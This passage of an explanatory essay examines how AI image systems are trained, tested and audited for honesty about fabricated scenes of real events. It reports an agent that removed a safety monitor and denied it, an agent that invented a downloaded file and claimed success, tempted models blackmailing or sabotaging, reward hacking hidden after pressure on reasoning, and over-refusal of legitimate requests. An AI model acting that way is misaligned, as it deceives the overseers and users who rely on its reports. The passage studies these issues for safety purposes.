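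The simplest way to teach a model these rules is to write example answers. For a question about the storm at Eastmere, a good answer would include the picture with a note that it is an illustration, while a bad one would present it with the words "Here is the entrance this morning". Training on good answers raises log p(y | x), the log of the probability that the model gives to the good answer y after the request x. Training on pairs can also make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The Spec itself contains such pairs, with one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them. OpenAI keeps their number small and usually chooses hard requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new edition's examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about an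 openly malicious forger of pictures would have this weakness, because the model mostly needs guidance on users who don't say why they want a picture.

A company can also use a grader, often another language model, to score the model's output against the text of the rule. Training then adjusts the model to raise its average score. This can cover far more situations than people could write examples for, but the model learns only from what the grader checks. If the grader checks the reply but not the picture, the model can get the top score for writing "this is an illustration" under a picture with an invented agency credit and timestamp. If the grader rewards disclosure and never penalises needless disclosure, the model may start attaching warnings to obvious cartoons.

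The third way is to train the model on the document itself, so that it learns the reasons for the rules and can apply them to new cases. Anthropic uses its constitution in training. OpenAI uses a related method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI says such techniques help but don't fully solve the problem, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

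If the assistant and the generator are separate models, these methods change the generator only if the company also scores the finished pictures and uses the scores to train the generator. Otherwise the assistant may learn to write more careful prompts and disclose more, but the generator will still draw a fake timestamp when a prompt asks for one. Even if one network does both jobs, the examples or the grader would probably need to cover pictures as well as words.

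The training that OpenAI has disclosed for its image products shaped the monitor and the thinking mode. It concerns what a picture may contain, not whether the assistant is truthful about the picture. OpenAI deliberately leaves the exact training recipe out of the Spec, so readers can't tell from it whether the company has graded any pictures against its honesty rules.

OpenAI tests its models against the Spec. In March 2026 it released an evaluation suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a measure of how well models follow the document. The suite is designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative scenarios. OpenAI believes the results show real and broad improvement over time, though newer models also have a slight advantage because the suite measures older ones against more recent policies. A high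 overall score would be weak evidence that a model follows the Spec when it generates pictures, unless the scenarios included picture generation and a person or model examined the images.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is testing new methods to teach the five values. The week before the new edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An assistant would be giving the same kind of false account of its own actions if it altered a face in a photograph and told the user that it had changed only the sky.

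## Can a system be trained to refuse fake scenes of real events?

A developer can build refusal into an image system by changing the generator or by controlling what goes in and out of it. Filtering the training data, removing concepts after training, and preference training can all change the generator. A check on the request and a monitor on the inputs and outputs only control which requests reach the generator and which pictures reach the user.

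### Changing the generator

A developer can start by filtering the training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) to reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. A generator trained on few examples of something usually draws it badly.

Filtering the training data is less effective against fake events, because a generator can draw combinations that never appeared in that data, such as a cat hugging an otter. A generator trained on ordinary photographs of ballot boxes and of people posting letters can draw someone stuffing a ballot box. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the photographs of ballot boxes, and then the generator couldn't illustrate a guide to voting either.

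Developers can also remove a concept from a finished generator. One method for diffusion models trains a copy of the network to do the opposite of what the concept's name would normally make it do. When the prompt contains the concept c, the copy learns to predict

ε̂(xₜ, t) − η [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t)]

where ε̂(xₜ, t) is the original network's prediction of the noise without any description, and η sets the strength of the effect. The part in brackets is the push that the word gives to the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. This can make a generator bad at drawing a certain politician's face or a broadcaster's logo. But there is no concept to remove for "this did not happen". A prompt for a flood at a real hospital mentions a hospital, water and a date, and the prompt would be the same if the flood had happened.

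Preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses to a request, can teach an assistant to refuse in words. A generator that only makes images can't do this, so the developer would have to train it to produce a harmless picture instead, such as an obvious cartoon.

This method works better for fake events than the other two because the comparison can cover the whole request, including a stated plan to pass the picture off as news. But the assistant may leave that plan out when it rewrites the prompt for the generator, so it is usually better to train the assistant this way than the generator.

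### Checks around the generator

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how much the surrounding checks contribute. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its policies and used the consensus of ten automated judgements to identify the pictures that did. It then counted how many of those the request check and the monitor would each have caught. It did this for the standard mode and the thinking mode, which it had trained to turn a violating request into a safe picture.

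| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the monitor | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one of them | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The training led thinking mode to produce violating pictures less than a third as often, but it made almost no difference to what users would have seen, because the checks caught a smaller share of the violating pictures in thinking mode. The training may have already eliminated the most obvious ones.

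Using two checks helps because they make partly different mistakes. In standard mode, the request check caught 60 violating pictures that the monitor missed. If the checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 2.9% of the violating pictures. Both missed 3.9%, so to some extent they tend to miss the same ones.

When a company releases a generator's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run the generator without the request check and the monitor. The effects of filtering, concept removal and preference training remain in the weights, but users can undo them with further training and share the modified versions. Filtering is probably the hardest to undo, because users have to teach the generator something it never learned rather than revive something it was trained to suppress. But filtering is also the least useful of these methods against fake events.

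### The Images 2.5 evaluation

In September 2026, OpenAI published a similar test of Sunburst and Flare, the two generators behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. It again wrote challenging prompts intended to produce violating pictures and ran them through the whole system. An automated evaluation sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked pictures, and violating pictures that the safeguards would have let through.

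Sunburst gave a safe picture in 77.0% of cases, and the system blocked 21.9%. A violating picture would have reached the user in 1.09% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, the previous model. OpenAI notes that these rates don't describe ordinary use, because most users rarely write prompts like these.

On political prompts, Sunburst would have shown a violating picture 0.35% of the time, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0. This two-thirds drop appears to be a difference of only two pictures. All of the published political percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, on which Sunburst let through one violating picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 three.

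OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If n prompts differ and all of them favour the new model, the probability that two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is 2 × (½)ⁿ. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only when n is at least six. Images 2.0 failed on only three political prompts, so even if Sunburst had never failed, the probability would have been 0.25. The political test was therefore too small to show an improvement over Images 2.0.

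Sunburst and Images 2.0 showed no statistically significant difference in how often users were shown pictures that broke the rules, either overall or in any policy area. Overall, Sunburst produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%), and the system blocked it significantly less often (21.9% against 23.1%).

The evaluation also doesn't measure truthfulness. OpenAI says that convincing deepfakes with sensitive imagery of real people, places or events violate its usage policies, but none of the nine areas in its results is specifically about false scenes of real events. Fabricated depictions of real people fall under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. A false picture of a polling station could therefore count as a safe generation if it broke no other rule. Political prompts ended in a safe picture 90.4% of the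 time, compared with 10.4% for sexual prompts, so most people who sent a political prompt would have received some kind of picture.

The test also doesn't measure how often the system refuses reasonable requests. A system that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the test's count of violating pictures shown. At 4 billion pictures a week, a check that wrongly stopped one legitimate request in a thousand would stop about 4 million a week.

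### What happens when someone asks for a false news story

Outside auditors have tested more directly whether people can get pictures that support false claims. In August 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested three image generators with 20 prompts based on its database of false stories that had spread online. xAI's Grok produced pictures that could support the false story for 16 of the prompts, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2.

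In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued. They took 20 false claims that had spread in the preceding weeks, leaving out those centred on named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse such videos. They entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings. For 16 of the 20 claims, at least one attempt produced a video that advanced the claim. One of these claims was about an election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

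Sora complied with 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt and refused 9, but rewording got a video for 5 of those 9, which raised the compliance rate from 55% to 80%. The 80% figure is more relevant to a determined forger, who can keep trying, and the 55% figure to a person who gives up after a refusal. The sample is also small. Even if the 20 claims were a random sample of false stories, a 95% confidence interval around the 80% would run from about 56% to 94%.

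Google's Nano Banana Pro illustrated false claims without any rewording. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) gave it 30 false claims, five from each of six subjects, chosen because a picture could plausibly support them. It produced a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt. In three cases, it added credible details that they hadn't requested. It drew a real presenter when they asked for a news broadcast on a certain channel, and it supplied the real chief executive's name for a false story about a restaurant chain. A refusal rule that checked only the user's words would have missed these details, because the system added them after receiving the request.

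More recent tests have produced similar results. Space Daily reported on a NewsGuard study in which Grok Imagine made convincing fake photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of the five politicians tested. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections 80% of the time. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders.

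OpenAI's 0.35% and NewsGuard's 80% can both be correct. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policies, using prompts it chose itself, while NewsGuard counted pictures that advanced a false claim. NewsGuard's measure is more relevant to fake news. But NewsGuard tested only requests for false claims, so its test, like OpenAI's, can't show whether a system also refuses too much.

### Are the failures technical?

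The audits suggest that developers can train a system to recognise these requests and lower their success rates, because the same companies have become stricter or more permissive within months.

The clearest example comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the centre ran between February and August 2026. Every tool made convincing false content, including an image of someone pushing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers repeated their image prompts in October, ChatGPT consistently responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI had become more permissive, and drew a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. *Major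 AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company among the six generators retested.

The cartoons also show that a developer can train a system to recognise one type of fake without making it cautious about others. OpenAI's system had learned to handle pictures of election fraud in the same month that NewsGuard reported the 80% figure for false claims about candidates.

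Blocking pictures of named people has been easier than blocking fake scenes of events. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main parties' candidates (Greene, 2025). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested image generators that year and found them particularly likely to produce disinformation about voting, while only some were vulnerable to prompts about candidates (CCDH, 2024). Midjourney failed in 65% of test runs. A filter can match a politician's name or face against a list, but a list doesn't help it catch a picture of an unnamed person stuffing a ballot box.

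Even when a prompt names a real person, companies differ mainly in what they choose to allow. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's 4o generator drew about half of the figures. OpenAI had loosened its restrictions on images earlier that year.

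Technical weaknesses remain. Systems that refuse a plain request may accept a reworded one, or one that avoids a name. They may also fail to recognise a harmful result when someone builds it through several harmless-looking edits, which is one reason OpenAI now analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together. Different versions of one product can apply the same policy unevenly. Ahmed reports that one version of ChatGPT refused to remove the "fictional" notice it had put on a fake government memo, while the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this inconsistency by October.

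### For and against refusing

Refusal has an advantage over every kind of marking because it stops the picture from being made. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's visible label with a free online tool in about four minutes. Even with the label intact, three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views, and many users appeared to believe they were real.

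A generator can also produce better evidence for a false story than its inventor had. One hoax about immigration officers detaining a toddler originally circulated with a blurry, cropped picture, and Rubinson and Chomnalez judged Sora's version more realistic. Someone without any skill could produce it in under five minutes. A refusal can be useful even if people can get around it, because faking the scene then takes more work, and some people who would make a fake on impulse wouldn't spend an afternoon on it.

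However, a forger who is refused can switch to a more permissive tool or download a generator, while people with good reasons for wanting a picture are more likely to go without. Many of them want scenes that a strict rule would prohibit. A director filming a drama about a disputed election needs a realistic ballot-stuffing scene. An election office may want one to train its staff, and a museum may want to show a historic disaster that nobody photographed. Satirists need to show recognisable people in situations that never occurred.

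It is also unclear how much harm these refusals would prevent. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, but the charity also asks how many of these pieces cause harm. If thousands of people see a fake picture but nobody acts on it, that picture is a weak reason to refuse a museum's request.

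Another objection is that the system often lacks the information to check whether an event happened. Many of the claims in the Sora test were less than three weeks old, and a model whose training data end months earlier contains nothing about events that recent. If it refuses requests it can't verify, it will refuse to illustrate real news, but if it allows them, it will help people make new hoaxes.

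Searching the web should help a system recognize false claims about events. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested whether voice assistants would read out false claims in realistic, radio-style audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. They conclude that access to accurate news sources can prevent bots from spreading false claims. Search works less well in the first hour after a supposed disaster, when there may be no reliable reports even if the disaster happened.

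The objection is much weaker if the rule concerns fabricated records rather than false stories. A generated "news photo" of a bridge that really did collapse this morning would still be false evidence, like the picture of the flooded cellar. The system can therefore apply the rule without establishing whether the bridge fell. It only has to recognize that the user wants a photorealistic picture of a specific, recent event at a real place, and most of that information is in the request. Voice assistants can't use the same approach, because whether they should read out a report depends on whether it is true.

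### Would a narrower rule work better?

A rule against photorealistic pictures of any real event would block hoaxes, but it would also block legitimate uses such as dramas and museum displays. Several narrower rules allow more of these uses.

Developers could refuse only pictures of real public figures. This would prevent many of the most damaging political fakes, and the companies already know how to enforce it fairly well. But it would also block much satire, and it wouldn't stop fakes of events that involve no famous person. The Sora test is a fair measure of this rule because its claims didn't centre on named officials, and Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20.

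Developers could instead train a system to refuse to include a real broadcaster's logo, a real newspaper's front page or a news agency's credit. A monitor can recognise these from their appearance, without any information about the event. Few honest users need them, because a film-maker can invent a channel. Some satirists would no longer be able to make spoof front pages, and teachers would have to use existing fakes as classroom examples.

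A test by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV suggests that such a rule is feasible but not widely enforced. CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts from real broadcasters, each with an invented claim. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made almost all of them and Gemini even imitated the BBC and *The New York Times*. Microsoft's Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused the false claim. German outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones, so a developer would need to test the rule on many more outlets than the most famous ones.

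Most of the videos in the Sora test were fake news broadcasts, which a ban on news framing would have affected. But some of the requests had explicitly asked for a news report, and a user blocked by the ban could ask for footage of the event itself instead. A shaky phone video of someone tearing up ballots may be more persuasive than a presenter describing it. The rule would also need to cover official documents, such as the Brennan Center's fake memo, because they use a government's authority to seem credible, just as a fake front page uses a newspaper's.

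For scenes without such framing, ChatGPT's cartoons are a reasonable compromise. An election office can still explain ballot stuffing with a drawing, and the system doesn't have to judge the user's motives or check the news. Film-makers lose the most because they need realism, but they can often set the scene in an invented town. A developer could limit the cartoon rule to identifiable places and recent dates, so that historical reconstructions and fully fictional scenes could still be realistic.

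Compromises of this kind work only if the altered picture is no use to a forger. Brennan Center researchers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots. The tool drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini then put the ballots back. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may be the best answer in certain cases. This looks like one of them, because Runway's tool had already produced the realistic person, the setting and the suspicious behaviour, leaving only a small detail for another program to change. A forger given a cartoon instead would still have to make it look real.

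## Can a model truthfully say what it made and what it changed?

When a system makes a picture, the assistant usually also says something about it, such as "I made this", "I changed only the background" or "this is a real photograph". These are sincere assertions, so the usual standards of honesty apply to them, whether or not a picture can lie. But the assistant often doesn't know whether they are true.

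### What the assistant has to go on

Suppose a user asks for a picture of Eastmere General under water and then, in the same conversation, asks where the picture came from. The assistant can answer correctly because the conversation contains its request to the generator. If the user uploads the file to a new conversation a week later, that record is usually missing. Making a picture doesn't change a model's parameters, so the assistant can't recall past pictures unless the product stores them and lets it search them. Otherwise, it can only judge from how the picture looks or use a tool to check for a watermark.

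Even in the original conversation, the assistant may not have seen the picture. If the generator is a separate model, the product can send the finished file straight to the user. An assistant that then writes "the water reaches the second step" is repeating the prompt it gave the generator, and the picture may show something else.

Using one network to both draw and describe images doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the items on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. For example, the model described Harry Potter holding a wand on a poster where he holds a sword. The researchers found the same gap in two smaller open-weight models, which they trained to draw 600 invented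 people from their names. The models drew the right hair and eyes but did little better than guessing when asked to describe those features.

The models in these experiments had to describe the pictures without seeing them. A developer can fix part of the problem by giving the finished picture to the assistant as an input, as well as sending it to the user.

### "I changed only the background"

Suppose a nurse uploads a photograph of herself outside Eastmere and asks the assistant to replace the car park with a garden. The assistant can honestly say "I asked for a change to the background only" straight away, but it needs to compare the two files before saying "I changed only the background", because the generator may also have narrowed her face.

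Software can do a simple version of this comparison. If x is the original, x′ is the edited picture, and K is the set of pixels that should have stayed the same, the average change is

D = (1/|K|) Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, summed over the pixels i in K.

If D is zero, nothing outside the background changed. But a generator that redraws the whole picture will alter almost every pixel slightly, so D is rarely zero. Because D is an average, it can also stay low when a small area changes a lot. If the nurse's eyes take up 0.5% of K and the generator changes each of their pixels by 40 brightness levels out of 255, D rises by only 0.2. Saving the picture as a JPEG can raise D by more than that. So the system would need to check faces and lettering separately, or have the assistant look closely at both versions.

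For some edits, the software can instead paste the original pixels back over everything except the background. The assistant's statement is then true because of how the software made the picture. This doesn't work if the user also wants the evening light in the new garden to fall on the nurse's face. The assistant should then say that the face has changed.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

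People also ask chatbots about pictures they found elsewhere. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested how well three chatbots answer. They made 20 videos of false claims with Sora and uploaded each one with and without its visible label, a moving Sora logo. Each time, they asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", so each chatbot gave 40 answers about the labeled videos and 40 about the unlabeled ones.

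| | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to identify the video as AI-made, label removed | 95% | 92.5% | 78% |
| Failed to identify it, label intact | 30% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Disclosed that it couldn't detect AI-generated content | 13% | 2.5% | 10% |

The label made most of the difference, though Grok took one labelled video for a segment from "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

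The bottom row is more relevant to honesty than the other two. Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which makes sense for measuring whether the user learned that the video was fake, but a chatbot that can't tell and says so is being honest. OpenAI told them that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT rarely mentioned this, and it told them that one of the fakes "does not appear to be AI-generated". This should be one of the easier failures to train away, because the correct disclosure is the same whatever the video shows.

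The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. Chatbots do also mistake real footage for fake. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about the claims it was checking, and it found 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a plane's cabin window as real. Another Gemini model dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published a correction.

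Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Both objections are reasons not to treat the 39 errors as typical of what ordinary users see.

A better test counts both the fakes a model misses and the real pictures it wrongly flags. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 fake notices, receipts, screenshots, charts and similar items made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, along with 450 real ones. GPT-5.4 identified 11.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the real pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 69.5% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. A small Llama model caught 86.3% of the fakes, but only because it called most pictures fake,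 including 79.6% of the real ones. The human annotators, by majority vote, caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real pictures.

How often a model's answer is right depends on how many of the pictures people ask about are fake. If one in ten is fake, then out of 1,000 pictures, GPT-5.4 would flag about 12 of the 100 fakes and 22 of the 900 real ones as fake, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. When it called a picture real, it would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who called every picture real. About a third of Opus 4.6's flags would be wrong.

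OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. Specialised training also helps. *ThinkFake* (2025) reports that general-purpose models failed to tell real pictures from generated ones, while a much smaller model trained for the task did well.

Recognising that a camera took a picture isn't enough to verify it, either, because a real photograph of a flood can be from another town or another year. *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test in which the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists. According to the news agency AFP, all seven failed to identify the photos' provenance correctly.

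### Do models recognise their own developer's pictures?

In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) collected cases for AFP in which a company's assistant failed to spot pictures from the same company's generator. In one case, people looking for Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, asked Google's AI Mode whether a picture that appeared to show him in Portugal was real. It said the picture was authentic, but a web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's generator, Nano Banana. In another, Gemini accepted as real a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, as did Microsoft's Copilot.

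The results from Yang and colleagues support this. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 caught six times as many fakes as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 and the generator that made the fakes both came from OpenAI. Generating an image and judging where one came from are different skills, and an assistant has little opportunity to learn what its company's generator produces unless the developer trains it on labelled examples.

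Language models have similar trouble recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten of them on text that they or other models had written. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models tended to credit the GPT and Claude families, apparently because they associated good writing with well-known names.

Gemini did much better in one small test. Chomnalez and Marchl gave it five pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro with the visible marks removed, and it identified all five as AI-generated. But Google says the Gemini app can check pictures for its SynthID watermark, which would explain the result even if Gemini can't recognise a familiar style.

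An experiment with portraits supports that explanation. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, found that Gemini was 10% less accurate on pictures with an invisible SynthID watermark than on ones without it. If Gemini could read the watermark by eye, it should have done better on the watermarked pictures. The researchers suggest that adding the watermark may smooth away some of the visible flaws that reveal a generated face. Judging by eye can still work fairly well under favourable conditions. When shown a real face and a generated one together, GPT-5.2 picked correctly 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, but a user with a single suspicious picture rarely has a real one to put beside it.

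### What a found mark means, and what a missing one means

Checking for a signal avoids much of this guesswork. OpenAI has a public verification page that looks for its Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks in images, and for the corresponding signals in audio and PDF files. If the page finds a signal, it reports that an OpenAI tool likely processed the content. OpenAI says the page won't reach a definitive conclusion if it finds none.

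"Processed" is a better word than "made" for a picture that carries OpenAI's watermark. According to OpenAI's help page, the watermark doesn't show how much of a picture its tools generated, or whether a model was editing something the user had uploaded. If the nurse asks ChatGPT to brighten the sky in a real photograph of Eastmere, the result can carry the same watermark as a generated picture of a flood that never happened. An assistant that called the brightened photograph fake because of its watermark would be discrediting a real photograph.

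The caution about missing marks is also correct, as a short calculation shows. Let s be the chance that the tool finds a mark in a picture that OpenAI's products processed, and f the chance that it finds one in any other picture. A found mark multiplies the odds that OpenAI processed the picture by s/f, and a missing mark multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). For illustration, if s is 0.7, f is 0.001 and the odds start out even, the probability that OpenAI processed the picture is about 99.9% after a found mark and still about 23% after a missing one.

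OpenAI can't give one value for s, because s depends on the file's history. Someone may have cropped or compressed the file heavily, or made it before OpenAI added marks. OpenAI also doesn't mark images that programmers make with some older models it plans to retire, including GPT-Image-1.5. A missing mark is even weaker evidence that a camera took the picture, because another company's generator could have made it without OpenAI's marks.

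Developers can build the same check into their own apps, so an assistant could run it before answering. If the check finds nothing, the assistant can say that it found none of OpenAI's marks and can't tell from this whether the picture is real. If the check finds a mark, the assistant still can't say "I made this for you last week", because the marks contain no information about the user or the prompt.

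### When the picture is evidence of the assistant's own work

An agent may have a reason to misreport what it did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that has to download a file with a broken tool. The agent makes up the contents, saves them as a file and tells the user that the download succeeded.

An agent with access to an image generator could do the same with a screenshot of a test it never ran, or a chart of results it never measured. A reviewer might well miss it. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged only 2 of the 100 fake charts, dashboards and similar displays, so using a second model to check the agent's pictures could be a poor safeguard. It would be safer to have ordinary software take the screenshot and draw the chart from the stored data, and to keep a log of every tool the agent used. The user could then check the agent's account without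 judging the picture.

### Could honesty training in text carry over?

Better tools and records give the assistant the facts, but it still has to report them truthfully. Developers already train models to do this in text, and they would save a great deal of work if that training carried over to what a model says about its pictures.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can carry over between different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

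The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. These conversations contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples but worked as well, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. Similarly, a model that has learned why it is wrong to give someone a false impression might apply that reason to an edited photograph, even if none of its lessons were about edited photographs.

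The same research shows that safety training can fail to carry over to new situations. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they could act using tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. If the training worked less well when models had tools, it could also work less well when they make pictures. A developer could reduce this risk by including image tools, failed edits and questions about old files in its honesty training. Kutasov and colleagues tested only text and tool calls, so we can't tell from their results whether this would work.

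Aerni and colleagues tested image outputs, but they trained the model to refuse requests rather than to be honest. They took Janus-Pro, an open-weight model that handles both text and images, and taught it to draw feet when a prompt contained the rare phrase "secondary balance units". They then used text training to teach it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase, although the refusal rates varied a lot between training runs. The model could still draw feet when the researchers gave it no chance to refuse.

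This is discouraging for any rule that depends on what a picture contains. The model had to connect the phrase with the forbidden subject, and training on words alone didn't reliably teach it to. But an assistant only needs to know that it called the generator to say that it generated a picture. Honesty about origin is therefore the most likely of these behaviours to carry over from text. Claims such as "I changed only the background" are less likely to carry over, because the assistant has to examine the result to know whether they are true.

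Developers also have to be careful about what they penalise. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

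Those figures come from written reasoning, not from pictures or from what a model tells its users, but the same mistake would be easy to make with image editing. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever the assistant admits that the nurse's face changed. The assistant can raise its score by leaving the face alone or by not mentioning the change. Not mentioning it may be easier to learn, particularly if the assistant doesn't control the generator. A better grader would first compare the two photographs to score the edit, then separately reward the assistant for describing the differences correctly. An assistant that altered the face and correctly reported it would lose marks for the edit but get full marks for the description.

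## Can a generator show which parts of a picture are guesses?

A reporter who doesn't know how deep the water was at Eastmere can write "about a metre" or leave the depth out, but a photorealistic picture has to show the waterline at a particular height, whatever the assistant says beside it. To make a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the generator must fill in about 3.1 million colour values. Blurring the uncertain part doesn't help much, because viewers may well mistake the blur for fog, movement or poor focus.

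Some guesses fill gaps in the request. *Draw and Tell* (2026) points out that a short prompt leaves the generator to choose the setting, style and composition. Others fill gaps in what the generator has learned. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues give the example of the 2025 Osaka Expo mascot, for which a leading generator produces a polished but made-up image. They blame the training, which teaches generators always to produce an image and gives them no way to signal that they lack the facts. Developers can train a language model to be calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but a picture has no obvious place to state confidence.

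### One blurred face, many possible people

The problem is easiest to see when a tool sharpens a real photograph. Take a security camera picture in which a face is only 16 pixels wide and 16 high, and a tool that enlarges it to 128 by 128. Each original pixel becomes a block of 64. If the camera simply averaged the light in each block, then

y = (1/64)(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄),

where y is the brightness that the camera recorded and x₁ to x₆₄ are the values the tool has to supply. One equation can't determine 64 unknowns. A recorded brightness of 120 fits a smooth cheek where every pixel is 120, but it fits equally well a block split between 80 and 160, which could be the edge of a scar. For the whole face there are 256 equations and 16,384 unknowns.

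A generative tool chooses among the possible faces according to

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x).

The factor p(y | x) rules out faces that wouldn't match the recorded pixels when shrunk, and p(x) favours faces that resemble the training data. The fewer pixels the camera recorded, the more the result depends on p(x), which contains no information about this particular person.

Older sharpening tools return something close to the average of all the possible faces. That average has the smallest expected squared error but looks blurred. A generative tool picks one face and draws it sharply. *Hallucination Score* (2025) warns that such tools can completely change text or give a face a different identity. The blurred average is less attractive, but its blur reflects how little the camera recorded.

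Comparing the sharpened picture with the original doesn't reveal invented detail. If the tool adds a scar but keeps the average of every block of pixels unchanged, shrinking the sharp face gives exactly the pixels the camera recorded. *HalluGen* (2025) calls this kind of invented detail an "extrinsic hallucination".

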